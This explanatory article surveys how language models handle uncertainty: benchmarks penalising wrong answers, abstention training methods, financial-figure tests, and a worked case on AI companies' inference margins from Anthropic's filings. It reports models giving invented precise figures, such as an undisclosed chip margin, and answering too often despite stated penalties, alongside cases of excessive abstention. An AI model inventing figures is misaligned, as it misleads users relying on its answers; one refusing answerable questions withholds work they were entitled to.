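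Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, and to do this in the main tests that developers already compete on rather than in extra tests of hallucination. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. If the penalty is hidden, a developer has to choose one level of caution for every use, and another developer who chose a different level may score higher.

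They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models, by between 3 and 13 percentage points, so a developer who adopted it would have fallen in the rankings. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score.

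Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard. GPT-5's average score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question mentioned the scoring. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have done better by refusing every question, so they were still answering too often for the penalties they had been told about.

The rule is harder to apply to a company's revenue, because an estimate can be nearly right. Suppose a model is 40% sure that revenue is within 10% of $40 million and 90% sure that it is between $20 million and $60 million. At t = 0.75, it should withhold the single figure and give the range. But a range from zero to $1 billion would be even safer and useless, so a fair test would also have to penalise wide ranges. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't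 know" leave out degrees of error and uncertainty.

### How current models score when errors cost points

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a large public comparison of models with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. An automated system wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including business, law and health. Models answer from memory, with instructions to abstain if they are not confident. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

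At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered more questions correctly (39%, compared with 36% for Claude). A program that refused every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. A few days later, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's new model had scored 13, mostly because it answered more questions correctly.

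Scores have since risen a great deal. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67, after the company had removed questions that had become too easy. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable, which answered 79% correctly, must have answered about 12% wrongly.

For non-public facts, another of the test's measures is more relevant. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right:

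hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

Fable's rate is about 12 out of 21, or a little over half. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% with certain settings. GPT-5's rate was 81% at launch. When a question is about a company that has never published its revenue, a model's behavior when it lacks the answer is what matters, and the model with the best overall score is far from the best on that measure.

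A low hallucination rate can come with fewer correct answers. The third-highest main score is 64, and the Gemini models are not in the top three. Since they made so few errors, they can have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for Fable. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the next-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, so a model does not need to know much to abstain well. The ranking also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty were 3 points instead of 1, Fable would score about 43, and a model with a 4% hallucination rate would beat it by answering only half of the questions correctly.

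These rates come from questions that all have published answers, so they may differ for facts that were never made public. A model might find it easier to recognise that Rolex keeps its sales private than to recognise that it has forgotten a detail of commercial law. But the Rolex case might also be harder, because there are published estimates the model could give as the answer, while the forgotten detail has no obvious wrong answer. The test also instructs models to be cautious, which most users don't do.

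### Asking models to abstain

Telling a model that wrong answers will be penalised does not always stop it from guessing. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked them to maximise their score on school mathematics, medical and graduate science questions. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

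This seems to conflict with the SimpleQA experiment, in which models abstained more as the stakes rose. The kind of question may explain the difference. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, which a model may recognise as unfamiliar, whereas a wrong solution to a mathematics problem can look as good as a right one. The studies also used different models. The SimpleQA result is probably the better guide for questions about a company's revenue, since they also ask a model to recall a fact.

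The I-CALM prompt from Zong and colleagues also made GPT-5 mini abstain more, but not enough for the scoring stated in the prompt. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4, so answering was the better choice only when the chance of being right was above 70%. The model got 64% of its answers right, so it should have declined at least some of the questions it answered. Its average under this scoring comes to 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by always abstaining.

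A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain did better by this measure. With it, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong, for an average of 0.45. But it gave only 47% of the answers it would have got right, compared with 81% under the fuller prompt. The plain instruction's effect also varied unpredictably across models, and Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. Zong and colleagues found that the announced reward for abstaining had the largest effect of the three parts of their prompt, while asking for a confidence level prevented blanket refusals.

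### Training models to abstain

Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that developers need to put the penalty into training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error, where λ corresponds to L. They first trained a small model on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. When trained without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether.

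The trade-off was less favourable on harder competition mathematics, with the model Qwen3.5-4B. The last two columns of the table give the scores under the penalty rule, in points per 100 questions.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
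| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

The small penalty was worthwhile, since the model gave up one correct answer per 100 questions and avoided five errors. Raising the penalty to 10 avoided another three or four errors but lost about 25 correct answers, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. When the researchers trained a single model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt, it responded only weakly, so a developer would need several models to serve users with different needs.

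Two papers from October 2026 cast doubt on whether abstention should be built into the answering model itself. Terven and colleagues used the same penalty rule, rescaled so that a correct answer scores 1 − t and an error scores −t. Training the model itself brought no consistent gain, and they identify one possible reason. The training method samples several responses to a question and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. If all of them are answers rather than abstentions, the same t is subtracted from every score, so it cancels out in the comparison and the model learns nothing about when to abstain.

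Their separate selector did better on trivia, but it also lost many correct answers. When the prompt simply stated the threshold, the model gave about 45 correct and 34 wrong answers per 100 questions. With the selector, it gave 26 correct and between 4 and 5 wrong, so users would have lost 19 correct answers to avoid about 30 errors. Part of that loss may come from grading mistakes. In a sample of 150 responses, the researchers found 40 correct answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong because the wording did not match, although correcting them left the selector's advantage on trivia almost unchanged.

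Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, ask what abstention training improves. They point out that one model might answer 5% of questions and get 99% of them right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes fewer errors and the second gives more correct answers, but these figures don't show which is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

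The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using TruthRL, a method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They compared these with the untrained models plus a filter, which sampled several answers to each question and withheld the main one if their meanings varied too much. To make the comparison fair, they held the share of questions answered constant. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions and 84.6% of the filter's fell on questions that the untrained model had got wrong. So TruthRL was only about as good as the filter at choosing when to abstain, and with either method about 16 in every 100 abstentions were on questions that the untrained model would have got right. TruthRL made fewer errors because it had become better at answering.

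This led the researchers to train models only to answer correctly and then add a filter based on the model's internal activity. When the methods answered the same share of questions, the new method's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8 to 9 points lower than those of two other training methods. The advantage over TruthRL was modest, and the new method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

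Zhang and colleagues' method is easier to adjust, however. An operator can adjust a filter without retraining, releasing more answers for casual questions and fewer for a credit decision. Zhang and colleagues also retrained TruthRL with rewards for abstaining of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should raise the confidence needed to answer from 25% to 50% to 75%, but the share of questions answered changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. This kind of filter does need examples with known answers to learn from. For revenue figures that companies keep private, developers would have to train it on published accounts and hope that it carries over, or collect examples through later-disclosure tests.

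### Whether users want models that abstain

A developer might object that people choose assistants that answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so tests with explicit penalties are less like ordinary use than tests without them. WildBench gives unhelpful replies low marks, which reflects a common view of what users want. Mohamadi and colleagues note that training on human preferences can treat abstention as unhelpful. None of these studies measured whether users would leave a more cautious assistant for one that guesses.

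The objection has some force when answers are easy to check. Someone trying to remember the name of a film may prefer three guesses to "I don't know", because they will recognise the right one. But a user who asks for a private company's revenue cannot recognise the right figure, and an invented one may look more helpful than an honest "I don't know" for as long as the company keeps its accounts private. The user's initial satisfaction is then weak evidence of whether the answer served them well.

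The supplier deciding whether to ship $200,000 of goods on credit might also reasonably want more from the model than "I don't know." If the goods cost $150,000 to make, the supplier earns $50,000 if the buyer pays and loses $150,000 if the buyer doesn't, so it needs to be more than 75% sure of being paid. A penalty of 3 for wrong answers produces the same threshold. A revenue figure that the model is 60% sure of would still be useful as one input among several, provided the model states that confidence and figures it gives with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time.

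## What tests on company finances show

No sound published test measures how accurately language models state the revenue, valuation or headcount of private companies. Researchers have mostly tested models on listed companies, whose regulatory filings supply the correct answers. Those tests show which companies a model tends to produce figures for and what kinds of errors it makes, but applying the results to a company that files nothing involves some guesswork.

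### Revenue questions about listed companies

In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Agam Shah and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology asked language models 197,011 questions about the revenue of 17,621 companies on US stock exchanges from 1980 to 2022. Each question was about one company's revenue in one financial year, in the plain wording an amateur investor might use. The models answered from memory, and the questions did not mention abstaining.

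A program extracted the figure from each reply. A figure within 10% of the true one counted as a success, a figure further off as a hallucination, and a reply without a number as neither. The tolerance was fairly generous, since a model could pass by giving the previous year's revenue for a company that had grown by 5%. For each year, the researchers calculated a success rate and, as in AA-Omniscience, a hallucination rate that excludes the questions the model got right.

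This hallucination rate can rise even when a model gives fewer wrong figures. Suppose a model gets 5 of 100 questions right and 45 wrong, and gives no figure for 50. Its hallucination rate is 47%. If it instead gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and gives no figure for 10, the rate is 80%.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 answered the full set of questions. GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, which were more expensive, answered a sample of 8,600, with similar results. The researchers ran the tests in February 2025, so all seven models are now old.

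Accuracy was much better for recent years. The larger Llama model gave the right 1995 revenue for 6.3% of companies and the right 2017 revenue for 54.2%. US companies' filings have been freely available online since 1995, so most of the 1995 figures that the model missed were public. Accuracy dipped for 2021 and 2022, which Shah and colleagues don't explain. The dip may have occurred because later reports and articles repeat a year's results, so the newest years had appeared in less text when training ended.

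Company size mattered too. The researchers measured it by market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares, and estimated how the odds of each outcome changed when a company was ten times larger. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

| Model | Odds of a right figure | Odds of a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
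| Llama 3 70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |

If GPT-4o had a 20% chance of giving the right figure for a company worth $100 million, it would have about a 39% chance for one worth $1 billion. The link between size and accuracy was about as strong with a tolerance of 5% or 20%.

Models were also more accurate about companies that drew more investor attention or had more readable filings, but these effects were smaller. Shah and colleagues compared companies one standard deviation apart on each measure. The odds of a correct figure were 11% to 77% higher, depending on the model, when more users of the trading app Robinhood held the company's shares, and 6% to 11% higher when more people looked up its filings. Attention from professional investors, measured by activity on Bloomberg terminals, made a difference of only about 1% to 2%. Filings that were harder to read lowered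 the odds by 3% to 9%. Because the study examined these factors separately, some of the apparent effect of attention may be due to company size.

### Why better-known companies draw more wrong figures

Models gave both more right figures and more wrong ones for larger companies, because they more often gave no figure at all for small ones. The odds of a right figure rose faster with company size than the odds of a wrong one, so when a model did give a figure, it was probably more reliable for a large company than for a small one.

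A user who sees only the answers might still be misled. A model trained on a lot of text about a company may easily recognise its name and have a rough idea of its size without having stored its 2009 revenue. That is enough for it to produce a plausible number. With an obscure company, the model is more likely to detect that it lacks the information.

Shah and colleagues found that the models gave more wrong figures for larger companies. They describe the errors as overconfidence and suggest that the models were more confident about large companies and recent years. But they never asked the models how confident they were or measured their internal probabilities, so the study doesn't directly show that the models were more confident in those wrong figures.

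### What this implies for private companies

A famous private company has many of the features that prompted models to answer in this test. Its name appears in a lot of text and journalists discuss its size, but there is no official figure that the model could have learned. If fame makes a model more willing to answer, while only published accounts make the answer right, models should give especially many wrong figures for famous private companies.

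A smaller experiment in the same paper gives this some support. The researchers asked the larger Llama model how many points Spanish football clubs had won in past seasons, and it did better on recent seasons and more successful clubs. The pattern therefore isn't limited to company filings. But league tables are public, so this experiment also doesn't show what happens when the answer is missing.

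The inference has other weaknesses. Among listed companies, fame and published accounts go together, so the data cannot separate their effects. Fame may also make it easier for a model to decline to answer, since many articles mention that Rolex doesn't publish its sales, but no such articles exist about a little-known family firm. Results also depend on the models' age, since newer ones decline to answer far more often under some conditions.

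A better test could use the same kind of data. Many companies in the sample listed on the stock market partway through the period, and a prospectus usually gives revenue for some years before the listing. Researchers could compare models' accuracy on those years and on later ones. The earlier figures would still be public by the time of training, but fewer documents would repeat them.

### Models that can search

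In August 2025, Hu, Jiao and colleagues tested 21 models and products, most of them with search tools, on 635 questions that finance professionals had written and checked (*FINSEARCHCOMP*, 2026). Some questions asked for current prices, some for a single past figure, and others for calculations across many periods.

The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search on the same questions. It got 22.7% of the single-figure questions about global markets right without search and 47.1% with it. On the harder calculations, its score rose from 13.1% to 25.0%. The best product, Grok 4 on the web, got 68.1% of the single-figure questions right, close to the 73.3% scored by human experts with search tools. On questions about Greater China, all the products were far behind the experts. Most of the researchers work at ByteDance, whose DouBao did best of the products on that set.

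Search seems to help less when the task requires a full analysis. *FinNextAssist* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, FinDeepResearch, models without search averaged 20.6, models with search 24.2, and systems designed for long research tasks 32.0.

*Finance Agent v2* (2026), from the testing company Vals AI, uses 927 questions at the level of a junior investment banker and reports scores from a private set of 450. Models can use a calculator and search US regulatory filings and the web. In June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.3%. These scores allow partial credit, but an answer that gets an essential fact wrong receives nothing. No model answered more than 46% of the questions perfectly. Models did well at summarising filings, with top scores above 70%, but badly at building financial models, where the best score was 23%.

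Newer models do better on some tests. In *FinFIRST* (September 2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 87.6% on individual grading points across 123 financial search tasks, and 69.1% under the strict standard for passing a whole task. Across all the models, 17.5% of attempts that reached the correct answer lacked a complete chain of evidence.

These search benchmarks reward persistence because their questions have answers that a long enough search can find. They don't show how the same systems would handle a question about a private company's revenue. A model that keeps searching for the company's accounts may end up with a number from an aggregator site, while one that stops sooner may correctly report that there are no public accounts.

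### The closest existing tests

The closest published work is *DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with some questions about figures companies have not disclosed. It tested nine models with search tools on 100 tasks, each a table with eight questions about each of eight companies or similar subjects. One table covers AI chip makers, including Groq and Cerebras. Cerebras was close to a stock market listing and had disclosed some of its finances. The correct answer for some cells is "not available".

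For those cells, a precise number scores 0, a wide range with an explanation of the method scores 0.5, and "not available" with a reason scores 1. This scoring favors the sourcing view, because even an excellent estimate earns at most half the marks of a refusal. It also can't show whether an estimate was accurate, since the examiners don't know the company's figure.

Models often invented precision despite instructions not to. Two people examined 500 answers that had lost marks. In 22% of these failures among the four strongest models, and 38% among the other five, the model gave a precise figure where the evidence supported only a range or nothing. These are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often a model invents a figure when asked for an undisclosed one. Xie and colleagues also don't give separate results for private companies, and one of their categories combines missing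 figures with conflicts between sources.

Other tests address the problem only indirectly. *IPO Finance Agent* (2026) tests models as analysts of SpaceX's stock market listing, when a private company discloses a lot of information. It also describes YC Bench, a test of predicting which startups will outperform others in the same Y Combinator group, but predicting success is different from predicting revenue. *CAME* (2026) forecasts listed companies' revenue for the next quarter, which is unpublished when the forecast is made. But the forecaster can use past results and published estimates, which might not be available for a private company.

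### Four kinds of error

A figure can belong to the wrong entity, such as a subsidiary or a single department. The clearest example comes from Al Ameen's own analysis software, not from a language model. In one set of articles about invented firms, eight of the software's 13 errors came from mistaking the size of a team, such as "a 14-person team", for the headcount of the whole firm. A language model could make the same mistake with a parent company's revenue.

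Figures for the wrong period are especially common with revenue. Hu and colleagues warned their question writers about the chip company NVIDIA, whose financial year doesn't match the calendar year. Its 2024 financial year ended in January 2024, so a model that gives that year's revenue as "revenue in 2024" is reporting sales made almost entirely in 2023.

A model may find the right documents but still use the wrong measure and combine the numbers badly. Xie and colleagues asked for the gross profit per vehicle of the Chinese carmaker BYD. GPT-5.5 found the profit margin of the car business, 20.2%, but applied it to the whole company's revenue of CNY 777 billion instead of the car business's CNY 602 billion. With 4.27 million cars delivered, that mistake would raise the result from about CNY 28,500 per car to about CNY 36,800. But the benchmark's reference answer is CNY 38,200, and according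 to its description of the case, the model's answer was 34% below that. The published inputs cannot produce either the reference answer or a figure 34% below it, so the example shows the type of error but also casts some doubt on the answer key.

The last type is an invented figure. Xie and colleagues asked for the profit margin on Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 chip, which Qualcomm does not disclose. Qwen 3.6 Plus answered 52.3% and cited a blog. The model either made up the number or repeated one from a blogger that no outsider could check. Claude Opus 4.7 replied that the figure was not available, and DeepSeek V4 Flash estimated a range of 40% to 55%. Even a listed company like Qualcomm, which publishes its accounts, keeps some figures private.

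A reader who has the source document can spot when an answer uses the wrong entity, period or measure. But if a model invents a figure about a private company, there may be no document that contradicts it.

### How a later-disclosure test would work

Examiners running a later-disclosure test would first choose private companies and specify the legal entity, period, currency and measure for each question. These details matter even for a simple question about a company's valuation. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) notes that an investment agreement in February 2026 valued OpenAI at $730 billion before new money, while the headline valuation after a $122 billion funding round was $852 billion. A model that answered $730 billion could be exactly right or 14% too low, depending on which valuation the question meant.

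Each model would then give its best estimate, a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure, and its confidence that the estimate is within 10% of that figure. It could also decline to answer. Examiners would ask once with search and once without, and save the model version, the date, the full reply and any pages the model retrieved. *LiveSearch* (2026) uses a similar procedure for financial questions whose answers change from day to day, tying each question to a time and a fixed correct answer. In this test, examiners would have to save the model's answer long before they had the correct one.

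Tests would also need a baseline for the model. The best published estimate from the same day is an obvious choice, because a model that merely matches it adds little beyond finding it. Yes-or-no questions need particular care. Most firms are not about to be acquired, so a program can often be right about a secret merger by answering "no" without any evidence. In Al Ameen's experiment, 465 of his software's 512 correct answers were guesses based on what is usual for such firms, and 359 of those guesses were "no".

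After the company files its accounts, the examiners can score three things.

The first measure is accuracy, the share of estimates within 10% of the filed figure. If the model's stated confidence is informative, estimates given with 80% confidence should be accurate more often than those given with 40%.

Interval coverage is the share of ranges that contain the filed figure. For 50 companies, about 45 of the 90% ranges should do so, though anything from 41 to 49 could be due to chance. If only 30 do, the model is overconfident. Coverage alone would reward absurdly wide ranges, so forecasters often use a score that also counts width, where lower is better:

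score = width of range + 20 × distance by which it misses

The factor of 20 applies to 90% ranges. If a company's revenue is $50 million, a range of $40 million to $60 million scores 20. A range of $10 million to $200 million also contains the answer but scores 190, and a range of $60 million to $70 million scores 10 + 20 × 10 = 210. Examiners would need to adjust for company size, or the largest companies would dominate the total.

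Abstention is harder to score, because the right figure existed but the model may have had no way to find it. One solution is to make the model guess after it declines, as Zong and colleagues did, and check whether those guesses are worse than the answers it gave without being pushed. Examiners should also record whether each reply included a statement that the figure was not public, since a figure that is correct by chance can still be a hallucination.

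### What could spoil the results

A model must not have learned the answer from the filing itself. Examiners can easily ensure this by scoring only replies they saved before the filing became public. Asking an older model about companies that have since gone public saves time, but it works only if all of the model's training ended before the disclosure. The developer's stated cutoff date may not settle this, because the developer may have updated the model later. Examiners would also have to switch off search, because even an old web page may have new figures on it.

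Leaks can make a model seem better at estimating than it is. Anthropic's draft prospectus leaked in September 2026, about a month before the public filing, so a model with search could have copied the leaked figures in early October. Examiners should therefore list the figures that were publicly available on the day of each answer and score companies with leaks separately from those without.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the public record lacked the information. Al Ameen added articles to his invented firms' records that plainly stated 235 facts the records had lacked. The four language models recovered between 51% and 73% of these facts, and the automatic grader could not score another 46 to 64 answers per model. Including some questions with known, published answers would help examiners tell whether a model read the record poorly or the record lacked the evidence.

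The most difficult problem is that companies that go public, and so disclose their accounts, tend to be large, successful and well covered by the press. Models may therefore do better on them than on companies that stay private. Shah and colleagues similarly found that models were more accurate on the 430 listed companies that had stayed on the market for all 43 years, which the researchers attribute to survival bias.

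Examiners can reduce this problem by choosing the companies before anyone knows which will publish, and by using other kinds of disclosure. Bankruptcy filings reveal the finances of companies that failed, and a listed buyer may publish the revenue of a private company it acquires. In the United Kingdom, private companies must file accounts at a public registry, usually within nine months of the end of their financial year, although small ones can leave out their revenue. The registry would provide many more companies and much shorter waits than stock market listings. But the results would still leave out a company like Rolex, which may never publish its sales.

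## A worked case: do AI companies lose money running their models?

Through 2025 and most of 2026, commentators argued over whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic lose money each time someone uses their models. Neither company had published accounts, so a language model asked about this could draw on many opinions but had no figures to check them against. Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026. They show whether the company lost money running its models over a few quarters, which is enough to test most of the earlier arguments.

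### What "profitable" can mean

People on both sides used the word "profit" for different things. The table shows an invented company with revenue of $100 million.

| Item | $ million | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | |
| Running models for customers | −35 | Inference margin: 65% |
| Customer support, payment fees and other delivery costs | −15 | Gross margin: 50% |
| Training new models | −50 | |
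| Sales, offices and other staff | −20 | Operating result: −20 |
| Interest earned | +5 | |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes | −85 | Net result: −100 |

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and the inference margin is the share of revenue left after paying for inference. The gross margin also subtracts the other costs of delivering the service. The operating result subtracts everything else the business spends, including the cost of training. The net result also includes items from outside the business, such as interest.

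Convertible notes are loans that the lender can swap for shares. When the shares gain value, the notes do too. If the company that issued the notes carries them at their current value, it records the increase as a loss, although it pays out no money. A company can therefore report a larger net loss because investors think it is worth more.

The invented company keeps 65 cents of each dollar it takes in after paying to run its models, yet its net loss equals its entire revenue. It is therefore accurate to say both that the company is profitable on inference and that it lost $100 million.

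Inference margin is not a standard accounting measure, so whoever calculates it decides what to include. If $15 million of the company's sales budget paid for answering free users, counting it would lower the margin from 65% to 50%. Companies also publish "adjusted" operating results, which leave out costs they choose to exclude, often the shares they give to staff.

### The argument before the accounts

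In August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company was profitable on inference. He was in a position to know, but had an interest in investors believing it. OpenAI published no accounts to support the claim. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT for free, so it mattered a great deal whether the claim included the cost of serving them.

Ed Zitron, who later obtained OpenAI's accounts, argued that the companies' costs kept rising. Newer models write long intermediate text before they answer, so one request can need more computing even as each unit of text gets cheaper. This may well be true, but rising costs reduce a margin only if revenue rises more slowly. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, reports that the company spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, against $4.4 billion a year earlier.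 That is a fourfold increase, but revenue grew thirteenfold.

Other people reasoned from market prices. Hosting companies sell access to open-weight models, which anyone can download, without having paid to train them. They charge by the token, a piece of text three or four characters long. Suppose a host charges $2 per million tokens of output and covers its costs. Anthropic charges $20 for the same amount from its model Opus 5.5, so even if Opus took five times as much computing to run, the cost would be at most $10 and the margin at least 50%.

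The factor of five is a guess, because Anthropic does not disclose how large its models are. The host may also be losing money. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) puts the lowest market prices below the cost of serving, with lenders funding the difference. If the host is selling below cost, its price is not an upper limit on its costs, and the first step of the calculation is wrong.

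The best-documented estimate came from PitchBook. In the June note *Anthropic*, Rolfes (2026) wrote that the company's gross margin was not in the public record. But there were figures for compute costs, which Rolfes put at $0.71 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and a projected $0.56 in the second. Subtracting these from a dollar gave margins of 29% and 44%. Rolfes expected a gross margin below 35% to put the company's fair value at least 70% below its $965 billion valuation.

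Even the companies had trouble predicting this number, according to Muppidi, in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*.

### What Anthropic's filings showed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, became public on October 26 with accounts to the end of June. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 IPO prospectus shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year and a net loss of $80.7 billion. The rising value of convertible notes accounted for $72.4 billion of the net loss, and other items outside the operating result accounted for about $7.7 billion.

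An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that these interim accounts are unaudited. Anthropic's third amendment, dated November 17, gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share and kept the warning that the information may still change.

Tully (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic measures its "compute efficiency" as revenue per dollar of computing cost. The table combines that ratio with figures from Sacra and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Subtracting the second-quarter figures from the half-year figures gives the first quarter's compute cost and operating result.

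| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

The clearest evidence is from the second quarter, when Anthropic's operating expenses totaled $10.6 billion, about $1 billion less than its revenue. Those expenses include the cost of running models for customers, so Anthropic must have made money on inference, however it divided its computing between customers and training.

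In the other two quarters the company had operating losses, but its revenue still exceeded its entire compute bill. If that bill includes nearly all the cost of serving customers, the inference margin was at least 28% in the first quarter and 42% in the third. These are minimums because the compute figures include training, as *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out.

Anthropic's explanation for its third-quarter loss, quoted by Rijo, was that it had bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost much more than multi-year contracts, and had taken a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and discounts also took about $600 million off revenue compared with the second quarter. Rolfes had said in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that Anthropic's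 revenue could keep growing if usage grew faster than prices fell. That happened in the third quarter, when revenue rose by $5.4 billion despite the cuts.

### How the earlier estimates did

According to the filings, first-quarter compute was about $0.72 per dollar of revenue, so the $0.71 Rolfes used was nearly exact. The match also means that the $0.71 included the cost of training. Analysts usually leave training out of gross margin, so the 29% and 44% were lower than gross margins calculated the usual way. Actual second-quarter compute was $0.48 per dollar of revenue instead of $0.56, so the same method gives 52% instead of 44%.

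Rolfes had called the third quarter the real test, because Anthropic would then pay the full price for computing rented from SpaceX. If the ratio of compute costs to revenue held, the case against the company's profitability would collapse. Instead, compute costs rose to $0.58 per dollar of revenue.

SemiAnalysis's forecast that Anthropic would make a third-quarter profit above $1 billion can now be judged more definitely than Bloomberg's early figures allowed. The forecast was right on the adjusted measure, which shows a profit of about $2.5 billion, but wrong on the standard measure, which shows an operating loss of $567 million.

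Sceptics also made predictions. On September 30, Gruber (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that anyone who believed Anthropic was profitable was crazy, and that the company would feed stories of profit to the press but would not claim a profit in writing. Four weeks later the prospectus reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter under standard accounting rules. Gruber had relied partly on the draft prospectus's $42 billion net loss for 2025, most of which was an accounting charge.

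The argument over whether Anthropic is profitable continued after its S-1 was published. Two days after the filing, Mowshowitz wrote that it was, citing $3.9 billion of cash from operations in the first half. On the same day, Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, described the company as a bank with a "money-losing AI side gig", because the $1.1 billion it earned in interest exceeded its operating loss. They relied on different figures from the same filing, and neither was writing about inference.

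### Where the 85% margin comes from

SemiAnalysis staff discussed the prospectus on October 27. In a Chinese account, *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, 许 reports their figures as an inference margin of 85%, a "compute margin" of 41% and an incremental gross margin of nearly 90%, and warns that these measures are not interchangeable. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, also presented the 85% as evidence against the doubters.

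许's summary gives the result without the calculation, but the published totals show what it requires. Let R be revenue, C the total compute bill, and s the share of that bill that paid for serving customers. Then

inference margin = 1 − s × C/R

In the second quarter C/R was 0.48, so a margin of 85% means that s was about 0.31. Roughly $1.7 billion of the $5.6 billion therefore went on serving customers, and the rest went on training, research and other uses. Before the filing, 22V Research (2026) assumed in a rough calculation that Anthropic sold half of its computing capacity to customers. With that share, the second-quarter margin would be 76%.

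The split depends partly on how analysts treat idle machines. 22V Research assumed that 60% of capacity was in use. At that rate, if an analyst had counted only the hours when machines were busy, adding the idle hours would raise the cost of serving from 15% of revenue to 25% and lower the margin to 75%. Analysts also have to decide where to assign the cost of free users and of Anthropic's own heavy use of Claude. Another choice is whether to subtract the fees that Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep on sales through their marketplaces, which bring in nearly half of revenue.

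The margin also depends on the assumed price of computing. According to 许, the SemiAnalysis team put inference revenue at more than $60 million per megawatt of capacity, up from about $16 million one year earlier. If the $60 million is a yearly figure, a margin of 85% implies a cost of about $9 million per megawatt. The team also said a recent contract with the data-centre company Nscale cost $100 billion per gigawatt, or $100 million per megawatt. That would be $10 million a year if spread over ten years, for a margin of 83%, or $20 million a year if spread over five, for a margin of 67%.

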